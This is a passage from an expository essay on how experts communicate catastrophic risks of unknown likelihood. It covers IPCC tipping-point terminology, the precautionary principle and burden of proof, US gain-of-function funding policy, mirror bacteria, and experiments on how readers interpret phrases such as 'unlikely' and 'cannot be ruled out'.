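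Joel Katzav, also a philosopher, argued with several climate scientists in 2021 that probability distributions usually misrepresent what is known about the future climate, and that it is better to report possibilities. A set of climate models is not a random sample of possible climates, and models that share code can share mistakes, so agreement among nine models in ten doesn't mean an outcome has a 90% chance.

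In 2018, Theodore Shepherd and colleagues proposed writing such reports as storylines. A storyline is a physically consistent account of how a past event unfolded or how a future one could, with no probability assigned. One for Antarctica might begin with the break-up of a particular ice shelf in 2060, follow the retreat of the glaciers behind it, and end with the water level in a particular harbour. Shepherd and colleagues argue that people respond to events more readily than to odds, and that planners can start from what would make their defences fail and work backwards. A storyline also separates what scientists know from what they don't. Glaciologists are much more confident about how far the sea would rise if a given glacier melted than about whether it will melt.

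The IPCC had earlier used "storyline" for the accounts of future societies behind its 2000 emissions scenarios. *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* (2024) describes how the scenario writers resisted pressure to say which scenario was most likely. They argued that technology and society are too hard to predict, and that people may react to the forecast. The second reason does not apply to ice, which does not react to forecasts. Ignorance is therefore the only reason to withhold odds on an ice sheet, and research may reduce it.

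The 2024 paper also reviews planning methods that depend more on a list of possible futures than on their odds. Planners test plans against many plausible futures, prefer one that does acceptably in most of them, and decide in advance how to change course. The US Bureau of Reclamation and seven states have used these methods to manage the Colorado River, and the Dutch government uses them for flood protection. The usual approach is to agree on a forecast and then choose the best response to it, which critics say rewards advisers for sounding surer than they are.

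### What the Paris workshop proposed

Participants in the Paris workshop of November 2025 wanted to drop the label "low-likelihood high-impact" because it made unknown odds sound low. The Sixth Assessment glossary had defined such outcomes as those whose probability is "low or not well known", so the label covered both events that scientists had studied and found improbable and events whose odds they could not estimate.

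The proceedings from WCRP and IPCC record a proposal to use the term "High Impact Potential" events for those "whose probability is not well known" but whose impacts would be severe on a large scale. "Potential" was chosen over "possible" and "plausible" to avoid implying a probability, and "high impact" was put first so that nobody would think the impacts were the uncertain part. The abbreviation is HIP, with "event" always written out in full to avoid the awkward "HIPE".

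The new term does not cover events that scientists have studied and found improbable. Stocker, Belcher and colleagues (2026) write in *Insights from Climate Tipping Point Science for the Forthcoming IPCC Seventh Assessment* that a key recommendation of the workshop was to define low and unknown likelihood separately, but the proceedings define only unknown likelihood. Stocker and colleagues add that warming can raise a likelihood that used to be low, so the old label may also go out of date.

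All of this is advice, not IPCC policy. The proceedings carry a disclaimer that they reflect only the participants' views and that the IPCC did not review them. The definition did not change between the draft annexed to the IPCC's *Progress Reports* (2026) in March and the final version in June. Stocker and colleagues, who finished their article in April, expected the search for agreement to continue while scientists write the Seventh Assessment Report. That report's chapter on tipping points still has "low-likelihood" in its title. The IPCC keeps drafts confidential until it publishes the report, so the public cannot yet see which definition the chapter uses.

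The separate assessment that the World Climate Research Programme is preparing for them has moved closer to the workshop's position. *High Impact events and tipping dynamics*, a set of draft slides by Hegerl, Liddy and colleagues, defines a tipping system partly by its "plausible pathway to high-impact consequences" and lists deep uncertainty about likelihood and timing as a common feature.

The sessions on communication had less success. Their facilitator, Sue Escott, told participants that deep uncertainty is almost impossible for policymakers to deal with and can paralyse them. The groups advised scientists to say what they know, what is less certain and what people are doing about it, and to move quickly to the consequences. They had no answer for a listener who asks how likely the event is. They also suggested comparisons with earthquakes, to remind people that they already live with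 uncertainty. But seismologists publish odds for earthquakes based on long records, so people in an earthquake zone can know roughly how often to expect one, though not when.

### Ranking one danger against another

Planners with a limited budget have to rank the possibilities they hear about, and refusing to give a likelihood does not spare them from using one. Suppose a sea wall costs £1 billion and would prevent £20 billion of damage if the sea rose by 2 m. Leaving aside its value in smaller floods and the fact that the damage lies far in the future, the wall is worth building if the chance of a 2 m rise is above

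1 / 20 = 5%

The city only needs to know whether the probability is above or below 5%. If the ice experts decline to say, city officials, who know much less about ice, will have to make that judgment. At the workshop, IPCC vice-chairs and other speakers from several regions made a related complaint, that uncertainty about triggers and thresholds limits the practical use of tipping-point research.

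One reply is that planners can sort their decisions by how serious a mistake would be. A 2019 IPCC special report took this approach, noting that people planning something they can easily alter often use the likely range, while people responsible for critical infrastructure also look above it. California's 2018 guidance on sea level, which Kopp and colleagues describe, told planners who could accept some risk to use the 83rd percentile and those who could accept almost none to use an extreme scenario with no probability attached. This works for a single hazard, but it does not help the owner of a power station decide whether to spend the next million on flood defences or earthquake protection.

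Another option is to put off the expensive part of the decision. A city can buy the land for a higher embankment now and build it only if certain warning signs appear. A storyline helps because it describes the signs to watch for, such as the break-up of an ice shelf. But the signs have to appear early enough to leave time for construction. Marjolijn Haasnoot, who works on such plans, told the workshop that early-warning signals were an important gap in the research. Ricarda Winkelmann, who studies ice sheets, said the classic statistical signals may fail for systems that respond as slowly as ice does.

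A planner can also ask for odds where they exist, and the US government's sea-level scenarios provide some. Its 2022 report put the chance of sea level rising more than 0.5 m by 2100 at about 50% in a world 2°C warmer, and kept much higher scenarios for testing plans. The IPCC could have gone a little further with its dashed curve by printing the 17% from the most pessimistic method next to it and explaining why it didn't trust the figure.

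### Keeping the list short

Almost any disaster can be put on a list of things with severe effects and unknown odds. Taken literally, the workshop's definition would include a collider creating a black hole that swallows the Earth, since the effects would be global and critics deny that anyone knows the probability. Betz's scheme would exclude it because the survival of old white dwarf stars is strong evidence against it, whereas there is no comparable evidence against a 2 m rise in sea level.

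The Paris participants added their own limits. An event has to matter on a large scale, and there has to be some certainty that its effects would be severe. Storylines should be based on published evidence. The group behind the separate assessment chose to cover only the most consequential outcomes, not every tipping point.

These rules shorten the list, but much still depends on the word "plausible", which looks like a judgement of probability. Someone who calls a 2 m rise plausible and a 10 m rise implausible has roughly compared their odds. Defenders can answer that plausibility is a test of physical consistency, which an account either passes or fails. That is fair where physics sets a hard limit, such as how fast ice can flow, but less convincing for a long chain of events, each of them possible. If a storyline has ten steps and each has an even chance of following from the one before,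 the whole sequence has a 1 in 1,024 chance. Adding detail makes a story more vivid but usually less probable, and a reader who gets no number may not notice.

Scientists can also rule out outcomes they once considered plausible. In 2017 the US government's highest scenario for global sea level rise by 2100 was 2.5 m, the most it considered plausible. After the Sixth Assessment Report it lowered this to 2 m. California had based its extreme scenario on the older figure, so planners who followed the state's strictest advice were using a global maximum half a metre higher than the current federal one.

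## Stating who must prove what before action is taken

In 2021 the European food panel wrote that a concern about the pigment E171 "could not be ruled out". EU law permits a food additive only if the available evidence raises no safety concern at the amounts people eat, so this unresolved doubt was enough to end E171's approval. American officials had a harder time restricting asbestos, even though it was known to cause cancer. The US Environmental Protection Agency banned most asbestos products in 1989, but the law then in force required the agency to prove that no milder measure would be enough. In 1991 a federal appeals court decided that the agency had not proved this and threw out most of the ban.

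The fifth view starts from cases like these and holds that "cannot be ruled out" is incomplete until somebody says what follows from it. Either the people who want to start an activity must show that it is safe, or the people who want to stop it must show that it is dangerous. Such a rule also needs a standard of evidence and a default for what happens while the evidence is missing. Expert bodies rarely make these rules, but they can name the one in force and report whether the evidence meets its standard.

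### Weak and strong precaution

The best-known rules of this kind are versions of the precautionary principle. At the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, governments adopted a weak form, agreeing that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This removes one excuse for delay without obliging anyone to act. Few people object to it, since people already take precautions against harms that may never happen, such as by buying fire insurance.

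Strong forms of the precautionary principle move the burden of proof to whoever wants to go ahead. The World Charter for Nature, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1982, says of risky activities that "where potential adverse effects are not fully understood, the activities should not proceed", which would stop nearly everything if taken literally. Scientists, lawyers and campaigners who met at Wingspread in Wisconsin in 1998 were a little more careful. They wrote that an activity's proponent should bear the burden of proof only once the activity "raises threats of harm", and they left open how much proof is enough.

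Under guidance the European Commission published in 2000, officials may put the burden of proof on the producer in a particular case, but not as a general rule. Their measures should be proportionate to the protection they want, take account of the costs of acting and of not acting, and stay provisional while scientists look for better evidence.

### The probability at which a precaution pays

The city that was deciding whether to build a sea wall used a rule that fits any precaution. Suppose a measure costs C and would prevent a loss L, which will otherwise happen with probability p. Without the measure, the expected loss is p × L. The measure is worth taking if that exceeds its cost:

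p × L > C, or p > C/L

Suppose a water company owns a dam with a new type of spillway gate. Reinforcing the gate would cost £2 million (C), and a failure would cause £400 million of flooding (L), so the threshold C/L is 0.5%. Other companies have run 1,000 gates of the same type for their full working lives, and none has failed. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the chance of failure is 0.3%. Even at that probability the expected loss is only £1.2 million, so the company can leave the gate alone. Its engineers can help the directors by reporting that the upper bound is below C/L. Reporting only that failure "cannot be ruled out" would be true but would not help them decide.

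If only 200 gates had completed their working lives, the bound would be 1.5%, three times the threshold. The true probability could still be far below 0.5%, so this does not show that the company should reinforce the gate. The company could look for a better estimate, or wait until about 600 gates have a clean record, when the bound would fall to the threshold. If it has to decide now, the decision depends on who has the burden of proof. The company has to reinforce the gate if it must show that the gate is safe, but not if it may carry on until the town downstream shows that the gate is dangerous. So the burden of proof matters only when the threshold falls inside the range of probabilities that the evidence allows.

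The formula assumes that the reinforcement would prevent every failure. If it would prevent only half, the threshold doubles to 1%. The formula also considers only the totals, but the company pays for the work and the town suffers the flood, so the two may not agree that only the totals matter. Finally, a bound from a clean record does not account for argument error, such as the possibility that the other 1,000 gates hold back less water than this one.

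Argument error matters most when L is enormous, because C/L is then tiny. Suppose a year of gain-of-function work in one laboratory is worth $10 million and a pandemic would cost $10 trillion. The work is then not worth doing if its chance of causing a pandemic is more than one in a million. The lowest estimate from critics is 100 times that threshold, while Ron Fouchier's estimate for his own laboratory is 33,000 times below it. Even a small chance that his analysis is wrong could therefore put the risk above the threshold.

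### Who chooses the standard of evidence

Chemistry and engineering cannot determine how much a flood matters compared with the money spent on steel. Philosophers have disagreed since the 1950s about whether scientists can leave such judgements to others.

Richard Rudner argued in 1953, in "The Scientist *Qua* Scientist Makes Value Judgments", that scientists cannot avoid making value judgments. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner would want far more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. He also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had wanted to be that the first atomic explosion would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction. Arthur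 Compton supposedly set the limit at a three-in-a-million chance of one.

Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists should report how probable a hypothesis is rather than accept or reject it, and the people who have to act can combine that probability with what they care about. One batch of polio vaccine might go to children or to animals, and a mistake would be much worse with children, so both decisions can use the same probability but not the same verdict of "safe". By the same reasoning, engineers who call the dam gate "safe" have chosen a threshold on the company's behalf, which they could avoid by reporting "at most 0.3%".

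Rudner anticipated this reply. He wrote that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that it is the right one. The dam engineers had to accept that the other gates were similar enough to count, and they chose 95% confidence. At 99%, their bound would have been 0.46%, which only just passes.

Heather Douglas revived the argument in 2000 with a study of research on dioxin, an industrial pollutant. Pathologists read the same slides of rat liver on three occasions between 1978 and 1990 and counted different numbers of cancers. Some slides were borderline. Calling these cancerous raises more false alarms, while calling them harmless misses more real dangers. Which mistake is worse is a question of values, and in Douglas's example it arises before anybody has a probability to report. The food panel faced a similar choice when it let studies of pure nanoparticles count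 as evidence about a pigment that only partly consists of them. In Douglas's account, values may affect how much evidence a scientist demands but may never substitute for evidence.

Gregor Betz, who classified types of worst case for climate science, defended Jeffrey's side in 2013. He argued that scientists need not weigh the consequences of being wrong if they hedge a claim until it is beyond reasonable doubt. That is true, but "cannot be ruled out" is such a claim, and it is safe because it tells the reader almost nothing.

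Jeffrey seems right about the last step. A panel that can give a probability or a bound should do so and leave C and L to people who answer to the public. Douglas is right that value judgements enter much earlier, and declining to give a verdict does not remove them. The panel can publish them, for example by giving the result under both a strict and a lenient reading of the slides. If both readings lead to the same decision, the disagreement about values has no practical effect.

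### Possible harm on the other side

Some people would forbid any action that might end in disaster, whatever the probability. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson calls this a "mere possibility argument" and has proposed tests for it. The first is to drop any possibility that contradicts established science. The next is to ask whether there is an equally good reason to think that the action might prevent the feared harm, or have some other effect that counts in its favour. Hansson's example is a second bridge between Sweden and Denmark. Building it might lead to a nuclear war through some unforeseeable chain of events, but so might not building it, and the two possibilities cancel. Toby Ord and his co-authors made the same point about the dropped pencil. The possibilities do not cancel for a new species of earthworm, because releasing it brings far more uncertainty than leaving it where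 it is.

The doubt about E171 passes these tests. Laboratory studies found broken DNA strands, and nobody has suggested a comparable way the pigment might protect DNA. When opposing possibilities do not cancel out, Hansson gives more weight to a harm if it is new, if nothing limits its spread in space or time, and if it disturbs a complex system that is now in balance, such as an ecosystem or the climate.

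The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein went further in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He accepts weak precaution but thinks the strong form forbids every option, including doing nothing. A government that bans genetically modified crops until somebody proves them harmless may leave people hungry. A regulator who holds back a drug until its safety is certain may let patients die of the disease. Neither harm can be ruled out, so strong precaution, applied consistently, forbids the ban as well as the crop. Sunstein thinks people fail to notice this because they consider only the risks that come easily to mind, and fear losing what they have more than missing a gain.

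Defenders of precaution have a decent answer. Daniel Steel, a philosopher who wrote a 2015 book on the principle, requires a precaution to pass the same version of the principle that people use to justify it. If a slight suspicion of harm is enough to ban the crop, a slight suspicion that the ban will cause hunger is enough to forbid it, and that version is useless. If the principle requires a plausible mechanism and a catastrophic outcome, it will often rule out one option and allow the other. Stephen Gardiner would apply strong precaution only where nobody has reliable probabilities, the worst outcome is unacceptable, and people would lose little by playing safe. Sunstein himself accepts special precautions against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate.

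This answer defeats Sunstein's objection to the sweeping versions, but it requires somebody to judge that the evidence for one danger is better than the evidence for the other. That comparison is a rough judgement of probability, so strong precaution still needs some sense of the odds, though not exact ones.

### Gain-of-function rules since 2014

Gain-of-function research shows how hard the comparison can be, because each side involves a serious possibility. The US government has changed its position several times on who must prove what.

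The U.S. government (2014) paused new funding that October for any project that could be "reasonably anticipated" to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals through the air. A project could be exempted only if the head of a funding agency found an urgent public health or national security need for it. A laboratory could not get an exemption by showing that its work was safe. Marc Lipsitch, co-author of the critics' estimate, called the pause "really excellent news", according to Scientific American's *U.S. Suspends Risky Disease Research*.

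Officials expected to write a permanent policy in less than a year, but it took them more than three. In December 2017, the Department of Health and Human Services announced that it was lifting its pause and adopting a review framework. The framework followed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Recommended Policy Guidance for Departmental Development of Review Mechanisms* (2017), which required reviewers to be satisfied that the potential benefits justified the risks and that no safer method would answer the same question equally well. This put the burden of proof on scientists seeking funding, but only if their virus met the advisory board's two "likely" conditions, on spread and virulence. Research on a virus that only might meet them did not need this review.

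Four projects went through the review, according to *Research Reviews*, a page kept by ASPR, the department's emergency preparedness office. The reviewers accepted two, with changes, and rejected the parts of the other two that involved enhanced pandemic pathogens. So few cases between 2018 and 2024 suggest that more applications were decided by how the word "likely" was applied than by the reviewers.

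A broader policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, and universities had prepared for it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The day before, President Trump signed the executive order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), which suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and gave officials 120 days to write a new policy. The order's definition covered research that could have significant consequences for society and would "seek or achieve" one of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen more transmissible. On that wording, the definition did not cover an experiment that might accidentally make a virus more transmissible unless the experiment actually did so.

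The replacement came more than ten months late, on 20 July 2026. In the U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), officials closed the gap by adding research with "a substantial risk of achieving" such an outcome. They then sorted experiments by how likely the outcome is:

| How likely the experiment is to have a listed outcome | Federal funding |
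|---|---|
| It aims at the outcome, achieves it, or has a substantial risk of doing so | Banned |
| It could potentially have the outcome | Allowed only after an independent body has reviewed it |
| The outcome is "technically possible, but highly unlikely" | No special review |

In all three rows, the policy concerns only outcomes that could seriously harm society. Under the last row, a bare possibility does not count, which is an unusually direct answer to "cannot be ruled out". That row's wording comes from the policy's definition of having "the potential". The middle category instead covers research that "could potentially" have an outcome, so a careful researcher must assume that the definition applies there too.

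By the C/L rule, "highly unlikely" is the wrong test for a catastrophe. If a one in a million risk of a pandemic is too high, a 1 in 1,000 risk is far too high. However, the policy applies "highly unlikely" to the chance of creating a dangerous virus, which must then escape and spread to cause a pandemic. If the chance of escape and spread is 1 in 10,000 a year, the combined risk is one in ten million, a tenth of the threshold. The exemption is therefore reasonable for a well-run laboratory and doubtful for a careless one, but the definition does not distinguish between them.

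Researchers who apply for federal money must now state in writing whether their work falls into either of the first two categories. Those who deliberately give a false answer can lose funding for up to five years, as can those who fail to recognise and report unexpected dangerous results. The review body may audit up to a quarter of the negative answers each year. A researcher who reports a harmless project loses perhaps three months to a review, so the sensible course is to report anything doubtful, which shifts the burden of proof further than the definitions suggest.

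The American Society for Microbiology, now called ASM, raised Sunstein's objection. Allen Segal, its chief strategy officer, said the government should invest in safe facilities "rather than taking the risk of prohibiting research to detect, prevent, and treat illness", according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Officials had partly anticipated this objection. They exempted the development of essential medical products and, in a footnote to the definition of the banned research, told readers to weigh its possible contribution to medicines against the harm. Anyone applying the ban must therefore first do some of the cost-benefit analysis it was meant to replace.

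The older suspension remains in place until agencies issue guidance and the review system exists. The policy gives a deadline of 120 days for guidance in one place and 180 days in another, which means either mid-November 2026 or mid-January 2027. NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* keeps potentially dangerous projects on hold until the agency has set its own requirements, and ASPR has promised details of the review body "at a later date". As in 2014, a temporary default has outlasted its timetable, and scientists who might have shown their work to be harmless have had no one to review their evidence. A rule about who must prove safety also needs a reviewer to receive the proof and a deadline for the reviewer's answer.

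### Mirror bacteria

The molecules of life come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like gloves. All known organisms build their DNA from right-handed units and their proteins from left-handed ones. Chemists can already make some of these molecules in the opposite form, and a mirror bacterium would be made entirely of such reversed molecules. Nobody has made one, and Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, estimates that mirror life could arrive in 10 to 30 years.

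In December 2024, 38 scientists warned about mirror bacteria in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), published in *Science*. Some had hoped to create such bacteria themselves, and most had begun as sceptics. They argued that immune systems recognise germs largely by molecular shape and would respond weakly to reversed shapes. Experiments had shown that mirror proteins resist the cutting that normally prepares a germ's proteins for the immune system, and do not reliably trigger antibodies. Viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror ones, and many other predators might leave them alone. Mirror bacteria could live on nutrients that have no handedness, which exist in soil, water and animal bodies.

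"Confronting risks of mirror life" warns that "we cannot rule out a scenario" in which a mirror bacterium invades many ecosystems and causes lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. It also sets out the mechanism and identifies which parts are judged likely. It then places the burden of proof on those who want to create mirror life, saying that nobody should do so "unless compelling evidence emerges that mirror life would not pose extraordinary dangers".

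Adamala and colleagues gave no probability, and their argument hardly needs one. They thought the foreseeable benefits were small, because chemists can make useful mirror molecules without a living mirror cell. C is therefore small, while L might include much of life on Earth. That makes C/L so low that no present evidence could show the probability to be below it. The case also passes Hansson's tests, since nobody has described a catastrophe that only mirror bacteria could prevent. It has all the features he considers aggravating, because the organism would be new, could spread without limit, and would disturb ecosystems.

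They also limited what the precaution would restrict, which helps with Sunstein's objection. They would stop work aimed at creating a mirror bacterium and the production of a complete mirror genome or protein set, but they wanted no new restrictions on making mirror proteins for drugs or on most research into synthetic cells. Ting Zhu, a biochemist whose laboratory makes mirror molecules, called for more dialogue and described science as a long history of "trials and errors, uncertainties and risks", Smithsonian magazine reported. Trial and error works well when people can recover from the errors, but Adamala and colleagues expect the escape of a mirror bacterium to be irreversible.

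A more serious difficulty is what would count as compelling evidence. Nobody can test how a mirror bacterium behaves in a forest without making one, and the warning rules that out. Researchers can test some links in the argument with harmless mirror molecules, for instance by measuring how immune cells respond to them. A strong response would weaken the case for alarm, but it is hard to imagine such experiments showing that mirror bacteria would be safe in every ecosystem. Adamala and colleagues never say which results would change their minds, so their conditional ban may in practice be permanent. They could reply that this would be no great loss, since mirror bacteria are of little use.

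Other bodies have since taken up the rule and changed its wording. Participants in the Spirit of Asilomar, a 2025 biotechnology conference, signed an entreaty against creating mirror life "unless future research convincingly demonstrates that it would not pose severe risks" (quoted in Think Global Health). This test is stricter, because research might rule out "extraordinary dangers" and still leave severe risks. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. Several American funders have said they will not fund attempts to create mirror life, while Britain's main public research funder has only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people could misuse.

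The US government went furthest, in a footnote to its July 2026 policy. The footnote classes creating a mirror organism as "enhancing the harmful consequences" of a biological agent, which puts it in the banned category. It does not mention mirror genomes or protein sets, which the scientists had also wanted to stop, and it has no "unless" clause. Officials must review the whole policy at least every four years, so new evidence could still change the rule. The ban applies only to federally funded work. The government "strongly" encourages laboratories that take no federal money to adopt equivalent procedures, and warns that refusing may count against them if they later apply for it.

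## What readers understand by "unlikely", "possible" and "cannot be ruled out"

The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria gave no probability for the disaster they could not rule out, so each reader had to guess how likely the scientists thought it was. Psychologists have studied such guesses since the 1960s, first by asking people to turn phrases into percentages and later by asking what else they infer from the wording.

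Their experiments point to three misreadings of statements about a possible harm. Some readers conclude that the experts think the harm is probable, and others conclude that it won't happen. Readers may also conclude that the scientists disagree with one another. Different phrases encourage different mistakes, so a panel that rewords a sentence to avoid one mistake may cause another.

### The percentages people attach to words

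Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, combined ratings from several older studies into a table of 115 phrases, so that they could compare people's usage with that of AI language models. These are some of the entries:

| Phrase | Probability people attach to it | Number of ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Possible | 46% | 2,663 |
| Can't rule out entirely | 36.5% | 27 |
| Small chance | 29% | 27 |
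| Unlikely | 20% | 1,752 |
| Very unlikely | 12% | 1,304 |
| Almost impossible | 8% | 559 |
| Highly improbable | 5% | 851 |

On these figures, "can't rule out entirely" suggests a probability above one in three, nearly twice that of "unlikely". But 27 ratings are too few to reliably rank phrases with similar estimates. Where an older study had published only ranges, Duan and colleagues also used the midpoints, which may differ from the average answers.

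The bottom of the table matters more for rare disasters, and no phrase except "impossible" has an average estimate below 5%. If a panel calls a one in a million risk "highly improbable", readers' average estimate will be about 50,000 times too high. A few very high answers can pull up an average, so a typical reader's estimate may be closer, but ordinary words cannot separate one in a million from one in a thousand. In medicine, *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, a review of 24 studies, also found that people took "rare" to mean a 10% risk on average. European medicine leaflets use "rare" for side effects that affect fewer than 1 patient in 1,000.

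Averages also hide how much individuals differ. *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, by the epidemiologist Adam Kucharski, reports the results of his online quiz, which more than 5,000 people took. Their answers varied most for "realistic possibility", which is officially defined in Britain as a chance of 40% to 50%. When the quiz asked whether "could happen" or "might happen" was more probable, people split almost evenly. The participants were volunteers, and one in five rounded every estimate, so the figures are rough.

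Serious harm may push estimates up further. Elke Weber and Denis Hilton suggested in 1990 that a severe event draws people's attention to the higher probabilities that a phrase allows. If so, readers will take "possible" to mean a higher probability for a pandemic than for a rainy afternoon.

### "Unlikely" and "a small possibility"

Two phrases can suggest the same percentage but differ in whether they lead readers to think of reasons why something may happen or reasons why it may not. Psychologists call this property directionality, and they test it by asking people to finish a sentence. After "It is unlikely that the area will be flooded, because", most people choose "it is far from the river". After "There is a small possibility that the area will be flooded, because", most choose "it is close to the river".

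*Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) reports eight experiments on this difference, with 4,150 participants in total. The researchers preregistered all eight, recording their plans in advance so that they could not adjust their predictions to fit the results. The team included Theodore Shepherd, the climate scientist who proposed storylines as an alternative to probabilities.

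In the first experiment, 301 UK residents judged forecasts containing one of four phrases: "unlikely" or "the likelihood is low", which the IPCC recommends, or "a small probability" or "a small possibility". On average, participants put each phrase at between 15% and 19%, with no statistically significant difference. But 91% of those who read "unlikely" and 86% of those who read "the likelihood is low" finished the flood sentence with a reason against a flood. Only 43% did so after reading "a small probability", and 21% after "a small possibility".

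The second experiment compared "unlikely" with "a small possibility" among 481 people. They gave "unlikely" a slightly higher probability, 24% compared with 19%. Yet 97% explained "unlikely" with a reason the event might not happen, while only 20% did so for "a small possibility".

Participants saw a bar chart of 200 model runs, in which sea level rose by between 50 and 90 cm and most often by about 70 cm. They chose a figure to complete a sentence such as "It is unlikely that the sea level will rise by … cm". With "unlikely", 60% chose a rise that none of the runs had produced, compared with 11% for "a small possibility". The 86% who correctly answered three questions about the chart chose out-of-range figures as often as everyone else, so misreading the chart does not explain these choices.

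These participants were not exactly wrong, since a rise that no model produces is indeed unlikely. The result matters because the IPCC uses "unlikely" for events with a probability of up to a third, and readers who associate the word with things that never happen in the models will dismiss those events.

The choice of phrase can affect what people do. In a computer game that Juanchich, Shepherd and Sirota described in 2020, players who were told that a landslide was "unlikely" evacuated less often than players who were told that it had "a small probability" of occurring. Players may have heard "unlikely" as advice to stay put. In the second experiment in Collins and Mandel's *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (2019), words conveyed an implied recommendation more clearly than they conveyed a probability, and numbers did the opposite.

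### Do readers hear a dispute?

Participants in the second experiment also imagined a television discussion in which one of several climate scientists said that a temperature rise of 3°C was "unlikely", or that there was "a small possibility" of it. They could answer that this scientist probably agreed with the others, that the scientist probably disagreed, or that it was impossible to say. With "unlikely", 48% chose disagreement and 22% agreement. With "a small possibility", 22% chose disagreement and 47% agreement.

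Juanchich and colleagues attribute this to how people use such phrases in conversation. In an earlier study, people more often described a 30% chance as "unlikely" just after somebody said 50%, and as "a chance" just after somebody said 10%. Listeners who hear "unlikely" may therefore assume the speaker is contradicting a higher estimate.

The third experiment replaced the televised discussion with newspaper headlines, because a discussion invites people to imagine an argument. The 414 participants estimated how many of 100 climate scientists would agree with each headline. They expected more agreement with "a small possibility" than with "unlikely". The gap was 1.17 standard deviations for headlines about warming in Australia, a very large effect for a change of a few words, but only 0.21 for headlines about rainfall in Africa. Participants also thought the "unlikely" headline about warming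 had less evidence behind it, but the difference for rainfall was not statistically significant.

The fifth experiment attributed the forecast to the IPCC itself, which exists to report what scientists agree on. A sample of 802 people, chosen to match the UK population in gender, age and politics, each read one of four versions of a statement about warming of 3°C under medium emissions:

| Wording | Scientists out of 100 expected to agree | Said it drew attention to warming reaching 3°C | Average concern (1 to 4) |
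|---|---|---|---|
| "Unlikely" to reach 3°C | 42 | 34% | 2.64 |
| "A small probability" of reaching 3°C | 59 | 75% | 2.66 |
| "A 10–33% probability" of reaching 3°C | 62 | 79% | 2.80 |
| "Likely" not to reach 3°C | 40 | 39% | 2.70 |

The numerical range worked about as well as "a small probability". Comparing the range with "unlikely" is not quite fair, because the range began at 10% and the IPCC's definition of "unlikely" begins at 0. Reversing the statement did not help. In the fourth experiment, with 497 people, statements that an outcome was "likely" suggested more agreement than equivalent statements that the opposite was "unlikely", but in the fifth, "likely" combined with "not" scored lowest of all.

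Readers' expectations explain part of these results. In the sixth experiment, 873 people first said how much warming they expected in the UK. Those who then read that warming was "unlikely" to exceed 2.3°C under low emissions thought fewer scientists would agree than did those who read that there was "a small probability" of it. When the figure was 4.1°C, under current emission trends, the wording made no significant difference. Many participants already expected more than 2.3°C, so "unlikely" contradicted what they believed. They may have taken the word more as a sign that this forecast was wrong than as a sign that scientists were divided.

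Participants had weaker expectations about UK winter rainfall than about global warming, and for rainfall the wording had no significant overall effect on how much agreement or evidence they perceived. Most people have no prior view on what a mirror bacterium would do to a forest. If these results carry over, calling such a harm "unlikely" may give them less of an impression of dispute than it does with global warming.

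The evidence that wording affects worry is weaker still. In the fifth experiment, all four wordings produced about the same concern. One participant commented that the negative wording could cause alarm by suggesting that somebody was denying the severity of the event. So in the sixth experiment Juanchich and colleagues asked instead how much concern and action the statement was meant to trigger, and "a small probability" scored higher. This shows what readers thought the writer wanted, not that they became more worried, although the paper's discussion says "unlikely" reduced concern. The landslide game is better evidence that wording affects behaviour, because it recorded what players did.

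### What "possible" and "can" describe

Answers to the question of how high the sea may rise usually contain "can", "could" or "possible". In *Can > Will*, Teigen and Filkuková (2013) found that people use "can" for extreme outcomes, yet believe those outcomes are probable. Juanchich et al. (2023) describe a similar tendency to complete statements about what is "possible" with the lowest or highest value in a range.

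Even when people say what "will" happen, they often choose the minimum outcome, which may have only a 5% to 10% chance of being the exact result. This is partly logical, because a sea that has risen by 70 cm has also risen by 50 cm. But someone who hears "the sea will rise by 50 cm" may take 50 cm as the forecast rather than the minimum.

"Can" may have the opposite effect and make an outcome sound more likely than it is. Suppose that 4 of 200 model runs reach a sea-level rise of 90 cm. A scientist who says that the sea "can" rise by 90 cm is correctly describing the top of the range, but listeners who take "can" to mean "probably will" will plan for an outcome that 98% of the runs don't reach. That could be wise for a nuclear power station, as long as the planners know how few runs reach that level.

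The IPCC's sentence about a sea level rise "approaching 2 m by 2100" likewise attaches "cannot be ruled out" to an extreme value. The experiments on "can" suggest that some readers will take it as a forecast. Others, used to scientists naming extremes, may discount the figure too much.

### Tests of "cannot exclude"

Direct tests of "cannot be ruled out" are rare. The best concern court testimony by firearms examiners about whether a particular gun fired a bullet. Garrett, Scurich and Crozier (2020) ran two experiments in *Mock Jurors' Evaluation of Firearm Examiner Testimony*. A 2020 summary under the same title by CSAFE, an American research centre for forensic statistics, gives the details.

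In the first experiment, 1,420 people read a summary of a criminal case with one of seven versions of the examiner's conclusion, and then decided whether to convict. Compared with an "inconclusive" result, a "match" tripled the rate of guilty verdicts, and adding phrases such as "a reasonable degree of ballistic certainty" made no difference. The effect was weaker only when the examiner said that the defendant's gun "cannot be excluded" as the source, which doubled the rate.

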